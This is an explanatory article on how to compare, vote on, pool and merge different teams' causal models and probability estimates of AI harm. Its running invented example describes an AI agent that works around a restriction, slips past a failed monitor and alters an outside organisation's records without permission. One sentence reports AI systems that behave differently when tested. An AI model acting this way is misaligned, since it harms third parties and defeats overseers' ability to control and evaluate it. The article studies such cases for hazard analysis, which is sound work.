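# Combining Different Teams' Causal Models of AI Harm

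## What a causal model of AI harm is, and how teams come to differ

Hazard analysis is the systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm, often with estimates of how likely each is. Engineers developed its formal methods from the 1940s onwards, first for military equipment and later for spacecraft, nuclear power plants and passenger aircraft. In the past few years, researchers have begun to adapt these methods to artificial intelligence (AI). Teams that analyse the same AI system often disagree about how it could cause harm. They may name different causes, connect the same causes differently, or assign different probabilities to the same step. Anyone who has to act on their findings then needs a way to compare the accounts, combine them into one, or average their results.

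Rismani, Dobbe and Moon define a hazard in *From Silos to Systems* (2024) as a state of the system or a condition that could be a source of harm. Analysts look for hazards inside a system boundary, which encloses the parts that somebody on the project can control. In their example, a firm repairing a roof can put up fences on that roof but not on the neighbour's. They also argue that many AI hazards arise between components. For instance, a classifier may satisfy a fairness constraint, but an analyst who checks it separately from its training data will miss what happens when a harmful dataset goes into it.

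### Why test scores are not enough

Most public attempts to estimate AI risk consist of scores on tests of what a system can do. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, object that such a score is only an input to a risk estimate. If an AI system solves most of the exercises in a hacking test, the damage that follows still depends on who obtains the system, what they attack and how well the target defends itself. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, add that ignoring how such factors interact can make an estimate too high or too low. Some AI systems can also tell a test from real use and change their behaviour to suit, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), so their scores may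 not reflect how they behave with users.

Touzet and colleagues want analysts to combine scenarios, which lay out the steps from hazard to harm, with estimates of how likely and how severe those steps are. Most AI studies keep the two separate. A causal model is a precise way to write down the scenarios, as a set of variables and a statement of which ones directly affect which, and how. A causal graph shows the variables with arrows from cause to effect. An arrow from A to B shows that A directly affects B but not how, so the graph doesn't show, for example, whether A alone is enough to cause B.

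### The forms such models take

An analyst drawing a *fault tree* starts from an unwanted event and works backwards to the failures that could produce it, joining them with AND and OR gates. For the event "an AI-enabled disinformation campaign destabilises an election", Touzet and colleagues join "the AI generates highly convincing fake media" and "human oversight fails to detect the fakes" with an AND gate. The finished tree yields the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures sufficient to cause the event.

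An *event tree* runs forwards from a single starting event, and at each fork something either happens or does not. For example, the starting event might be a developer releasing a system that can write convincing phishing messages. The forks are then whether criminals adapt it, whether existing defences detect the new attack, and whether the attack reaches critical infrastructure. Multiplying the probabilities along one path gives the probability of the outcome at its end. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure, and Jackson and colleagues take it as a template for AI.

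A *Bayesian network* is a graph in which every variable has a table of probabilities, with one row for each combination of its direct causes' values. The table for "AI-enabled cyberattack succeeds" might have rows for combinations of a more or less capable AI system, a richer or poorer attacker, and a weaker or stronger target. Analysts can also work backwards from an observed outcome to calculate how much more probable each contributing cause has become, which *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) calls diagnostic reasoning. A standard network cannot contain loops, so it is awkward for modelling attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

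*Structural equations* state each variable as a function of its direct causes. *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern, 2020) illustrates them with Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle that shatters if either of them throws. An AI version might be an agent that deletes a file (D) if the user asks for it (U) or if a clean-up routine runs (R). The equation is then D = U ∨ R, where ∨ means "or". To work out the effect of an intervention, the analyst replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Setting R to 0 stops the clean-up routine, but the agent still deletes the file if the user has asked for it.

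There is no consensus on which form of model suits which AI risk. Jackson and colleagues warn that when several groups model the same scenario in different forms, comparing the outputs becomes a separate problem. Two teams with the same beliefs may produce diagrams that look completely different.

### An invented example with three teams

The following case is invented, although it resembles real incidents that have attracted rival explanations. A company gives a routine task to an AI agent, a system that carries out work on a computer by itself. In the course of the task the agent alters records on an outside website without permission. Three teams investigate. Between them they use five variables, each of which is either 1 (present) or 0 (absent):

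- T, trained persistence: training rewarded the agent for pressing on past obstacles.
- I, unclear instructions: the task description does not say where the agent's permission ends.
- W, working around a restriction: the agent gets past a barrier instead of stopping.
- M, monitor failure: the software that watches the agent fails to block the action.
- H, harm: the outside organisation is left with wrong records.

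Team A, whose members study training, blames the agent's persistence. Team B, whose members run the company's systems, reads the task description and the monitoring logs, and concludes that unclear instructions led to the workaround and that a working monitor would have stopped the harm. Team C suspects both training and instructions. It runs a version of the agent trained without the reward for persistence, sees the same workaround, and drops T from its account.

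| Team | Causal graph | Equations | Considered and rejected | Never considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | T → W → H | W = T; H = W | – | I, M |
| B | I → W; W and M → H | W = I; H = W ∧ M | – | T |
| C | I → W → H | W = I; H = W | T | M |

The sign ∧ means "and". The equations are the simplest possible and assume that every cause works without fail. A more realistic version would replace them with probabilities. The equations still give a probability of harm for each team, which is P(T) for Team A and P(I) for Team C. For Team B it is P(I) × P(M), if unclear instructions and monitor failures are independent.

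### Four sources of difference

Some disagreements are only about words. In *Comparing Conceptual Structures*, Shaw and Gaines compare experts by whether they use the same term and whether they have the same concept in mind. They call it *consensus* when both match, *correspondence* when different terms cover one concept, *conflict* when one term covers different concepts, and *contrast* when neither matches. Conflict is the dangerous case when combining models. If Team B uses "monitor failure" to mean that no alarm sounded, and a colleague uses it to mean that the alarm sounded and nobody acted, a merged graph would contain one variable where there should be two. To find such cases, Shaw and Gaines have each expert rate an agreed list of items on scales that the expert devised. The experts then swap scales and rate the items again without seeing each other's ratings. If their ratings on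 the same scale diverge, they understand its label differently.

Teams' models also differ in scope. Teams draw the system boundary in different places or are trained to look for different causes, so each leaves out something the other studied. For example, Team B's model includes the monitor, which Team C left out. Suppose both teams put the chance of unclear instructions at 1 in 5, and Team B puts the chance of monitor failure at 1 in 10. Team C's probability of harm is then 1 in 5, and Team B's is 1 in 50. The teams agree on the only number they both estimated, so the tenfold gap comes entirely from a variable Team C never considered.

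Teams have a structural disagreement when they have examined the same candidate variables and arrows but disagree about which belong in the model. Teams A and C have both examined training as a cause of the workaround. Team A includes an arrow from training to the workaround and Team C rejects it, so at least one of them is wrong about that arrow. Teams A and B name no common cause of the workaround, but neither has examined the other's candidate, so their disagreement is not structural. Each may be right about the cause it studied and wrong only in leaving out other causes. Formal tests exist for whether two such models can both be true.

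In a parameter disagreement, people accept the same model structure but assign different numbers to it. Two members of Team B might share its graph but put the probability of monitor failure at 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, so their probabilities of harm also differ by a factor of ten. More data on monitors could settle their dispute, but no amount of it would settle the one between Teams A and C.

Nuclear regulators use a similar division. In *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) separate uncertainty about completeness, about the model and about parameters. (PRA is probabilistic risk assessment, the quantified form of hazard analysis.) They concede that model and parameter uncertainty can be hard to tell apart. For example, if Team A came to believe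 that trained persistence causes a workaround once in ten thousand tasks, it would keep its arrow from T to W but agree with Team C for most purposes. Analysts keep the categories separate because they handle them differently. They can carry a range of parameter values through a calculation, but for rival structures they usually have to rerun the model under each assumption and see whether the result changes.

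### "We did not consider it" and "we rejected it"

An ordinary causal graph looks the same whether a team tested for an effect and found none or never tested for it. Neither Team B's graph nor Team C's has an arrow from T to W, but only Team C left the arrow out because of an experiment. Counting the graphs as votes would give two to one against trained persistence, even though only one team has evidence against it.

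Friedenberg and Halpern (2020), in *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas*, repair this by adding one item to the model. Alongside the equations, each expert supplies a *focus function* 𝒢, which lists for every variable the candidates that the expert considered as possible causes. The direct causes in the expert's model must all come from that list. On paper, a plain arrow marks an accepted cause, a crossed-out arrow marks a cause that the expert considered and rejected, and the absence of any line means that the expert never looked. In the invented case, the lists for W are:

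- Team A: 𝒢(W) = {T}
- Team B: 𝒢(W) = {I}
- Team C: 𝒢(W) = {T, I}, with the arrow from T crossed out

For H, the list is {W, M} for Team B and {W} for Teams A and C.

Their example comes from chemistry. One expert studies a reaction and finds that the combined quantity of two reactants must reach 9 when it is freezing, 5 when it is cool and 4 when it is hot. Another expert studies how one of the reactants forms, ignores temperature in the reaction itself, and reports a single threshold of 5. Taken as complete statements, the two rules contradict each other. With the focus lists attached, the simpler rule looks like the finding of someone who had only watched the reaction in cool conditions, and a decision-maker can reasonably prefer the more detailed one. The argument depends on experts reporting honestly and fully what they considered, and they may not remember every idea they quickly dismissed.

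A blank can also mean that analysts knowingly left out a risk. Drouin and colleagues point out that analysts do this because no method exists for the risk, because resources ran short, or because its contribution seemed negligible. Their examples include ageing equipment and the effects of how a plant is organised. An analyst can calculate a pessimistic bound for such a risk and show that including it would not change the decision. Nobody can do this for a cause that nobody has thought of, so their guidance relies on safety margins and monitoring for those causes.

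Gaps in a causal model matter more because readers tend not to notice them. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested this with trees for the event "a car fails to start", some of which lacked whole branches. People barely noticed what was missing, and experienced mechanics did little better. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, studied the same effect, in which people do not move the full probability of a removed branch to the branch marked "all other". Cars are familiar and have a short list of faults, so there is little reason to expect reviewers of an AI agent to do better. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, say that current AI assessments often rest on undocumented assumptions, and their framework requires assessors to write down the reasoning behind each estimate. For anyone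 combining several teams' work, the most useful part of such a record is the list of causes each team ruled out and why.

### What the combined model is for

A user who wants a complete list of pathways, perhaps to plan tests, should keep every pathway that any team proposed. In the invented case, the list includes trained persistence, unclear instructions and monitor failure. Trained persistence stays on the list despite Team C's experiment, because checking a false lead takes little effort and missing a real pathway may lead to serious harm. The user can draw up this list without settling the teams' structural disagreement, but should not read it as a causal model that all three teams would accept.

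Ranking remedies is more demanding, because it requires predicting what would happen under each intervention. Team A would retrain the agent, Team C would rewrite the instructions, and Team B would either rewrite the instructions or repair the monitor. Suppose Teams A and B are both right about the workaround and either cause is enough, so that W = T ∨ I. Then, as with Suzy and Billy's bottle, rewriting the instructions doesn't prevent the workaround if training has already made the agent persistent. Neither team could have found this out from its own model, so the natural approach here is to merge the models into one. Teams can also agree on a ranking while still disagreeing about causes. If Team B is right about the monitor, repairing it prevents the harm whichever cause produced the workaround. More generally, Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can give very different figures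 for annual damage and still rank the remedies in the same order.

Other users need a probability of harm, typically to compare with a limit set by a regulator or a company. They can pool the teams' probabilities into a single number, or keep the models separate as an ensemble and examine the spread. For enforcing a limit, Jackson and colleagues suggest conservative assumptions and upper bounds. They also report a worry from their workshop that many current methods give only lower bounds, because they cover only a fraction of the scenarios that exist. Missing pathways do make an estimate too low, but a missing safeguard makes it too high. If Team B is right about the monitor, Team C's figure of 1 in 5 is ten times too high.

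## Theory: why voting on causes and averaging probabilities can fail

The simplest way to combine several teams' causal models is to have the teams vote on each causal arrow and then average their probabilities. But voting can produce a graph that is not a possible causal model, and averaging can make events appear related even when every team believes they are unrelated.

### Voting on arrows

Suppose three teams study how a company comes to overlook its AI system's mistakes. They use the same three variables: staff rely heavily on the system (X), staff review its work only lightly (Y), and mistakes go unnoticed (Z).

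- Team 1 holds X → Y → Z. Staff who rely on the system review it less and so miss its mistakes.
- Team 2 holds Y → Z → X. Light review lets mistakes go unnoticed, and staff who see no mistakes come to rely on the system.
- Team 3 holds Z → X → Y. Unnoticed mistakes make the system look reliable, so staff rely on it more and then review it less.

Two of the three teams accept X → Y, two accept Y → Z, and two accept Z → X. A majority vote on each arrow therefore gives X → Y → Z → X, a loop that no team proposed. In a standard causal model, analysts calculate each variable from its direct causes, starting with variables that have none. They cannot do this here because every variable in the loop has a direct cause.

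Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, show that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. In their running example, an aid agency asks experts how rainfall, crop yields, political conflict and famine affect one another, and each expert supplies a loop-free graph. They then set four conditions for a rule that turns such graphs into one:

- *Universal domain*: the rule gives a result for every combination of loop-free graphs that the experts might submit.
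- *Acyclicity*: the result never contains a loop.
- *Unbiasedness*: whether the result includes a given arrow depends only on the experts' views about that arrow (independence), and the rule favours neither including it nor leaving it out (neutrality).
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no expert whose graph becomes the result whatever the others submit.

If there are three or more variables, no rule meets all four conditions. Suppose three teams split two to one over an arrow. Unbiasedness then requires the rule to follow either the pair or the lone team, whatever they think about other arrows. If the rule always follows the pair, it is majority voting, which can produce the loop above.

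Suppose instead that Team 1 can win alone on X → Y. Then Teams 2 and 3 must not be able to outvote it on Y → Z. Otherwise, the combined model would contain a loop whenever Team 1 held Z → X → Y and the other two held Y → Z → X. Team 1 would win on X → Y, the other two would win on Y → Z, and all three would agree on Z → X. Repeating the argument for the other arrows shows that Team 1 always wins, which makes it a dictator.

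The result is related to the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no reasonable voting rule always turns individual rankings into a consistent group ranking. *Graph Aggregation* (Endriss and Grandi, 2016) extends Arrow's theorem to many other kinds of graph, so using a different kind of diagram is unlikely to avoid the problem.

### Giving up one of the conditions

Bradley and colleagues consider what a user gains by relaxing each condition in turn. Relaxing universal domain sacrifices the least, when the facts allow it. If the experts agree on the order in which events happened, and accept that causes come before effects, no loop can arise, even under a rule that includes every arrow that at least one expert supports. This works for investigating a single incident, where logs record the time of each event, but not for the example of reliance, review and mistakes, because all three persist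 for months and may affect one another.

Majority voting is also safe if the experts can line up so that, for every arrow, all its supporters are on one side and all its opponents are on the other. The majority graph is then the graph of the expert in the middle. Teams 1, 2 and 3 cannot line up this way. Each is the only opponent of one arrow, so all three would have to stand at an end of the line, which has only two ends.

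Relaxing acyclicity would mean accepting the loop, which Bradley and colleagues regard as too great a departure from the usual view of causation. In the example the loop may well be real, but an analyst can represent it without a circular graph by dating the variables, so that reliance in March affects review in April. The result would be a model that none of the teams submitted.

A rule can give up neutrality by requiring more than a bare majority for an arrow. With *m* variables and *n* experts, a threshold rule is certain to avoid loops only if it requires more than (*m* − 1)/*m* × *n* supporters. Fewer than *n*/*m* experts then reject any given arrow in the result. A loop has at most *m* arrows, so fewer than *n* experts would reject at least one of its arrows, and at least one expert would have accepted the whole loop. That is impossible, because every expert submitted a loop-free graph.

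For five variables, the threshold is above 80%. When there are no more experts than variables, as is likely when a handful of teams study a complex system, all the experts must agree. In the earlier case of the agent that altered outside records, the three graphs share only the arrow from the workaround to the harm. A unanimous graph would therefore show no cause for the workaround, which the teams were asked to explain. Alrajeh and colleagues also give up neutrality, which they consider an unreasonable demand, but their method works only for models that pass a compatibility test.

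A rule can also break independence by letting the decision on one arrow affect another. One such rule puts the arrows to a vote in a fixed order and skips any vote whose outcome is already forced by earlier decisions. If the teams vote first on X → Y and Y → Z, the rule excludes Z → X and the result is Team 1's graph. If they vote first on Y → Z and Z → X, the result is Team 2's. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose which of these graphs results. Another rule picks the loop-free graph with the fewest total differences from those submitted. Here it produces a three-way tie, because each team's graph differs from the other two by four arrows in total and no loop-free graph does better.

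Bradley and colleagues raise a better reason to relax independence, but they don't offer a rule for it. Suppose five teams agree that releasing a certain model would lead to more successful cyberattacks, but each traces the effect through a different intermediate step. No two teams support the same arrow, so a majority vote returns an empty graph, even though every team believes there is a causal path from release to attack. This could easily happen in AI hazard analysis, where teams often specialize in different areas.

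The remaining option is to accept a dictator. Bradley and colleagues think this can be a tolerable compromise if one trusted expert draws the graph and everybody contributes to the probabilities.

### Two kinds of average

A user who needs only a probability of harm might ignore the graphs and pool the teams' final figures. *Linear pooling* takes the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. *Logarithmic pooling* takes the geometric mean of the odds, which for two teams is the square root of the product of their odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9.

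Suppose one team puts the probability of harm at 0.1% and another at 10%. The arithmetic mean is about 5.1%. The odds are 1/999 and 1/9, and their geometric mean is about 0.0105, which corresponds to a probability of about 1.0%. If a regulator had set a limit of 2%, the system would fail under the arithmetic mean of the probabilities and pass under the geometric mean of the odds.

The arithmetic mean is exactly right if one of the two teams has the true model and the user considers each equally likely to be that team. It therefore suits teams whose models rest on incompatible assumptions. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends it for someone who has consulted two experts and does not know which to trust. Bradley and colleagues also set out a formal argument for it. If the pooled probability of an event may depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event, and must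 be zero when they all give zero, then outside trivial cases the only possible rules are arithmetic means, with equal or unequal weights.

The geometric mean averages the teams' odds, treating each as a reading of the evidence. According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), it is exact when both teams are reporting the same evidence or when the user is averaging the results of two samples of equal size. If the teams had separate evidence, averaging would waste some of it. If two teams started from even odds and then saw independent evidence, the user should multiply their odds, which here gives 1 to 8,991, or about 0.01%. If both had started from a base rate of 1%, the same reasoning would give 1.1%. So the same two reports can justify very different answers, depending on the teams' starting odds and how much of their evidence they shared.

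Forecasters sometimes account for people having separate evidence by *extremizing*, or multiplying the average logarithm of the odds by a factor above 1. *Every pooling rule has its world* cites studies in which this improved forecasting tournament scores. For a rare harm, however, extremizing always lowers the estimate. A factor of 1.5 would cut the pooled 1.0% to about 0.1%, which is hard to defend if the teams worked from the same test results.

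The rules also differ in how they treat extreme estimates. If the lower team changed its figure from 0.1% to one in a billion, the arithmetic mean would barely move, but the geometric mean would fall from 1.0% to about 0.001%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) counts this as a merit because it gives real weight to experts' low probabilities. That is reasonable if the expert has a good reason for the low number, but in hazard analysis a team may also report a tiny probability because it overlooked a pathway. The arithmetic mean is instead vulnerable to high estimates. With two equally weighted teams, it can never fall below half the higher figure, so one alarmist team can keep it high. Unequal weights, perhaps based on the accuracy of each team's past estimates, would reduce both problems.

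Under linear pooling, which averages probabilities, the answer can also depend on whether the teams update on new evidence before or after the user pools their estimates. Under logarithmic pooling, the order makes no difference, a property that *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) calls external Bayesianality. *The Topological Fusion of Bayes Nets* (Matzkevich and Abramson, 1992) gives an example of linear pooling with two authors who agree that A influences B but assign different numbers. If each author updates after B occurs, one puts A at 97% and the other at 14%, for an average of 56%. If they average their probability tables first and then learn that B has occurred, the answer is 66%. A company that pools its teams' estimates before an incident may therefore reach a different conclusion from one that waits and asks the teams again.

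### Averaging the steps or the results

Hazard models usually multiply several probabilities, so the user also has to decide when to average. Suppose an AI system can cause harm only if a filter and a monitor both fail. Two teams agree that the failures are independent but disagree about how likely they are.

| | Filter fails | Monitor fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic team | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
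| Pessimistic team | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Average | 10.5% | 10.5% | 2.0% |

Averaging the teams' results gives a joint failure probability of 2.0%. Averaging each step first and then multiplying gives 10.5% × 10.5%, or 1.1%.

The gap arises because averaging the results does not preserve independence. Under the averaged probabilities, a filter failure is evidence that the pessimistic team is right and that the monitor is therefore also weak. This raises the probability of a monitor failure from 10.5% to about 19%. Someone who is unsure which team to believe should not treat the failures as independent, even though each team does.

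Bradley and colleagues work through the algebra for drought and political instability. If two teams' probabilities are *a*₁ and *a*₂ for one event and *b*₁ and *b*₂ for the other, the two methods differ by (*a*₁ − *a*₂)(*b*₁ − *b*₂)/4. The difference is zero only if the teams agree on the probability of at least one of the events.

The gap widens as safeguards are added. With five safeguards and the same two teams, averaging the results gives a joint failure probability about twelve times as high as averaging the steps. Averaging the steps can also give the higher figure. Suppose one team puts the filter's failure probability at 1% and the monitor's at 20%, and the other team reverses these figures. Both teams then put joint failure at 0.2%, but averaging the steps gives 1.1%, more than five times as high.

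Which method is better depends on why the teams disagree. If one team understands the system better overall, each team is likely to be right about both safeguards or wrong about both, and averaging the results is better. If their errors on the filter are unrelated to their errors on the monitor, averaging the steps is more defensible. One team in the table is more pessimistic about everything, so the lower figure of 1.1% could falsely reassure the user.

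The link that averaging creates between the safeguards reflects the user's uncertainty about the teams, and the safeguards need not be physically connected. An analyst could easily mistake the link for a causal one, and might then conclude that repairing the filter would make the monitor more reliable, which neither team believes.

Geometric pooling does not fully solve this problem. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (Pennock and Wellman, 1999) shows that it keeps two events independent when they are the only events in the model. Once both feed into a third, as two safeguards feed into a harm, they generally become dependent in the pooled probabilities. The paper also proves that no pooling rule can always preserve the independences everyone agrees on while meeting three other modest conditions: it respects unanimous probabilities, lets no single participant dictate the result,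 and does not let the relative likelihood of two outcomes depend on opinions about other outcomes.

### Agreeing on the graph first

Bradley and colleagues respond by splitting the task into two stages. The experts first settle on a graph, by one of the routes described above. For each variable, the user then pools the experts' probabilities given that variable's direct causes in the graph, and multiplies the results. The final probabilities keep the independences the graph implies. The user can also weight experts differently for each variable, giving the climatologist more weight on rainfall and the political scientist more weight on conflict. In their four-variable famine example, each expert supplies 9 numbers instead of the 15 needed to cover every combination of events.

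This is the same as averaging the steps, so it can miss the joint uncertainty in the table. Pennock and Wellman also object that the result of averaging within each table depends on which way the arrows point. Two networks can encode the same probabilities with an arrow reversed, yet averaging their tables gives different answers. This objection is serious for a network that only summarises probabilities, but weaker for a causal model, where the experts have agreed on the direction of the arrows.

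Experts who were outvoted on the graph can also interpret a request for probabilities in several ways. Suppose the agreed graph has an arrow from unclear instructions to an agent's workaround, but one team blames training instead. The user asks that team how probable a workaround is given unclear instructions. The team might answer as if it had found such instructions in a company's files. If it thinks careless companies both write unclear instructions and train their agents badly, its probability will go up. Or it might answer as if somebody had deliberately made the instructions unclear, which would not change its probability. It could also pretend to accept the agreed graph, although Bradley and colleagues doubt that there is a clear way to derive an answer from the team's own model. To compare remedies, the user needs the answer about a deliberate change, and should ask every team for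 it.

The two stages also interact, because when the experts accept fewer arrows, more variables are treated as independent in the final probabilities. Bradley and colleagues warn that this is a problem when the graph is sparse only because the voting threshold was high. For example, suppose a filter and a monitor each fail 10% of the time, but half of the filter's failures coincide with a failure of the monitor because both run on the same underlying model. The true probability of joint failure is 5%. If one team missed the shared model and the rule required unanimity, the agreed graph would leave it out and the estimate would be 1%.

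### Fusing Bayesian networks

Computer scientists have instead combined the networks themselves, keeping every dependence that any of them contains. An early algorithm by Matzkevich and Abramson starts with one network and adds the arrows of the next, one at a time. If an arrow conflicts with the order of the variables so far, the algorithm reverses it. The two variables must then inherit each other's direct causes so that the network can still represent the probabilities, and this can create new arrows. In their worked example, one network contains b → d and the other contains d → b. Reversing d → b creates a → d, an arrow that neither original network contained.

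Reversing an arrow is acceptable for calculating probabilities, because either variable can help predict the other, as with smoke and fire, but it misstates which one is the cause. If an algorithm reversed the arrow from an agent's workaround to the damaged records, the graph would imply that restoring the records could undo the workaround. A fused network may therefore be useful for predicting harm, but analysts should not use it to compare remedies unless they have checked the direction of every arrow.

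Peña (2011), in *Finding Consensus Bayesian Network Structures*, defines the goal more precisely as a graph that shows two variables as independent only where all the input graphs do, and that needs as few parameters as possible. Several non-equivalent graphs may meet this definition, and finding even one is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large problem. Peña therefore uses a shortcut from Matzkevich and Abramson's work, after correcting errors in two of their procedures. The user puts all the variables in one order, redraws each network to fit that order without adding any independence, and keeps every arrow that appears in any redrawn network. Finding the best order is also NP-hard, and a poor one adds many unnecessary arrows.

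Fused graphs grow dense because they include every dependence found in any one network, and because redrawing the networks to fit a common order adds more arrows. *Genetic Algorithms for Tractable Bayesian Network Fusion via Pre-Fusion Edge Pruning* (Torrijos, Gámez and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three simple networks have a treewidth of 2, but their fusion has a treewidth of 5. (Treewidth measures how tangled a graph is, and the time needed for exact calculation grows exponentially with it.) If every variable has two possible values, that increase makes calculation take about eight times as long. Dense graphs also need larger probability tables. A variable with five two-valued direct causes has a table of 32 rows, and probably none of the original teams estimated most of them.

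In a second example from Torrijos and colleagues, ninety-nine networks share the same simple structure and one contains many spurious links. The fused graph is essentially a copy of that one network. They propose finding the graph with the smallest average difference from the inputs, subject to a limit on treewidth. Their algorithm removes arrows from the input networks before fusing them, and in this example it recovers the structure that the ninety-nine share.

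*Informed Greedy Algorithm for Scalable Bayesian Network Fusion via Minimum Cut Analysis* (2025), by members of the same group, drops the fixed limit. For each arrow in the fused graph, the algorithm counts how many links it would have to cut in each input network to separate the two variables. It then removes the arrows with the lowest average counts. In simulations, the resulting graph was closer to the true structure than the input networks were on average, and about the same size.

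When a few teams have studied different parts of an AI system, pruning can remove a real pathway to harm that only one team looked for. These algorithms treat an unusual link as probable noise, which makes sense when many networks come from similar data and one source may be faulty or malicious. Before pruning a link in a hazard analysis, the analyst should check whether the other teams rejected it or never considered it.

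## Theory: merging models that fit together and weighting those that do not

In 2018, Alrajeh and colleagues proposed a way to combine causal models without a vote, which they extended in 2020. They merge two models only if both could be true together. When some models fail this test, the researchers build every merged model that remains possible and give each one a probability. Because the aim is to choose an intervention, the experts must supply structural equations as well as graphs.

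The values of a model's *exogenous* variables come from outside the model, and a *context* is one setting of all of them. Given a context, the equations determine the remaining variables, which are called *endogenous*. In the invented case of the agent that altered outside records, trained persistence (T), unclear instructions (I) and monitor failure (M) are exogenous, while the workaround (W) and the harm (H) are endogenous. As before, Team A's equations are W = T and H = W. Team B's are W = I and H = W ∧ M. Team C, which has considered and rejected T, has W = I and H = W.

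An intervention against an outcome is a smallest set of changes that removes it. When either of two causes is enough to produce the outcome, as with Suzy and Billy's rocks, the intervention has to change both.

### When one model dominates another

Model M₁ *dominates* model M₂ on a variable V if the two agree about V's causes among the variables they share, and M₁ is at least as detailed. Suppose Team D agrees with Team B that unclear instructions lead to the workaround but adds a step in between, in which the agent takes the unclear wording as permission (G). Its equations are G = I and W = G. Team D's model dominates Team B's on W because it meets conditions MI1 to MI3 below. MI4 is a looser substitute for MI2 and MI3.

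| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| MI1 | V's direct causes in M₂ are the variables of M₂ that come last before V on the paths in M₁. M₁ may add steps in between. | Par₂(V) = {B in M₂ : M₁ has a path from B to V with no other variable of M₂ between them} |
| MI2 | No outside influence in M₁ reaches V without passing through a cause that M₂ lists. | Every path in M₁ from an exogenous variable to V contains a member of Par₂(V) |
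| MI3 | If somebody fixes all the other shared variables, both models give V the same value in every context. | (M₁, u₁) ⊨ [S ← s](V = v) if and only if (M₂, u₂) ⊨ [S ← s](V = v), for all s, v, u₁ and u₂ |
| MI4 | The same as MI3, but only in contexts that match a chosen default setting. | As MI3, for all u₁ and u₂ compatible with the default v* |

Par₂(V) stands for V's direct causes in M₂, and S for the shared variables other than V. The expression (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in model M in context u, and [S ← s] means that an intervention sets the variables in S to the values s.

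The equations for harm show why a looser condition is useful. In Team B's model, monitor failure affects H directly rather than through W, so MI2 fails against the models of Teams A and C. MI3 fails too, because with a working monitor Team B predicts no harm where the others predict harm. MI4 requires agreement only when the exogenous variables that one team left out have their default values. A team may have missed a variable's effect because the variable never changed in the setting it studied. Here, Teams A and C studied an incident in which the monitor had failed. If a failed monitor (M = 1) is the default, all three teams predict harm after every workaround, so Team B's model dominates the other two on H, which it does not do if the default is a working monitor.

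Two models are *fully compatible* if their shared variables have the same possible values and, for each shared variable that has an equation in at least one of them, one model dominates the other. The dominant model can differ between variables. If M = 1 is the default, Team B's and Team C's models are fully compatible, because they have the same equation for W and Team B's model dominates on H.

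### What the merged model keeps

The merged model contains all the variables from both models. It takes each variable's equation from the dominant model, or from the only model that contains the variable. Merging Teams B and C therefore gives W = I and H = W ∧ M. Alrajeh and colleagues point out that criminologists had already merged two models of domestic violence by hand in much the same way. One model included the events that lead to an arrest, and the other covered the effects of an arrest on later violence.

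Their main theorem establishes five properties of fully compatible models. If two models dominate each other on a variable, they have the same equation for it, so the merged model can use either. The merged model has no loops. One variable lies upstream of another in the merged model exactly when it does in any original model that contains both. The order of merging makes no difference. Any statement about a team's own variables that is true in its model is also true in the merged model, as long as the variables the team left out have their default values.

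That proviso matters for hazard analysis because, in the merged model, Team C's equation H = W applies only to cases in which the monitor has failed. The merged model's overall probability of harm is 1 in 50, the same as Team B's, and Team C's 1 in 5 becomes the probability of harm given a failed monitor.

### Partial compatibility and its blanks

Team A's and Team B's models fail the full test on W. Neither team's only cause of the workaround appears in the other's model, so MI1 fails in both directions. Alrajeh and colleagues define a weaker relation for such cases, *partial compatibility*, which keeps MI4 but applies MI1 only to variables that both models contain. In the merged model, the variable has every cause that either team named, but its equation is undefined for combinations that neither team described.

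Teams A and B share no candidate cause of W, so they pass the weakened MI1 automatically. MI4 requires them to agree about W in the default setting, which they do if T and I are both absent by default or both present. The choice between these two defaults changes the merged equation:

| Trained persistence (T) | Unclear instructions (I) | W, if both are absent by default | W, if both are present by default |
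|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | undefined | 1 |

If both causes are absent by default, each team has found a cause that is enough by itself to produce a workaround, so a company whose agent has both problems must fix both. If both are present by default, each cause produces a workaround only when the other is also present, and fixing either one is enough. Because the same two models can lead to different advice, the user has to find out which background conditions each team worked under.

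Team C's experiment found the same workaround without trained persistence. If the task description was still unclear, the experiment tested the case T = 0 and I = 1, and its result contradicts the last column. The result does not contradict Team A, because the second-to-last column also has a workaround in that row. To show that training plays no part, Team C would have to test an agent trained to persist and given clear instructions.

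A merged model can still be useful when its equations contain blanks. Alrajeh and colleagues count a statement as true if it holds for all ways of filling the blanks, false if it holds for none, and undefined otherwise.

### Two correct reports can fit many joint models

The blanks remain even if the teams report probabilities from perfect experiments. Russo and Somers (2026), in *Operationalising Relative Causal Knowledge*, study two agents who each know how one of two causes affects a shared outcome, averaged over the other cause. They prove that, under mild conditions, infinitely many joint models fit both reports exactly but predict different effects from changing both causes.

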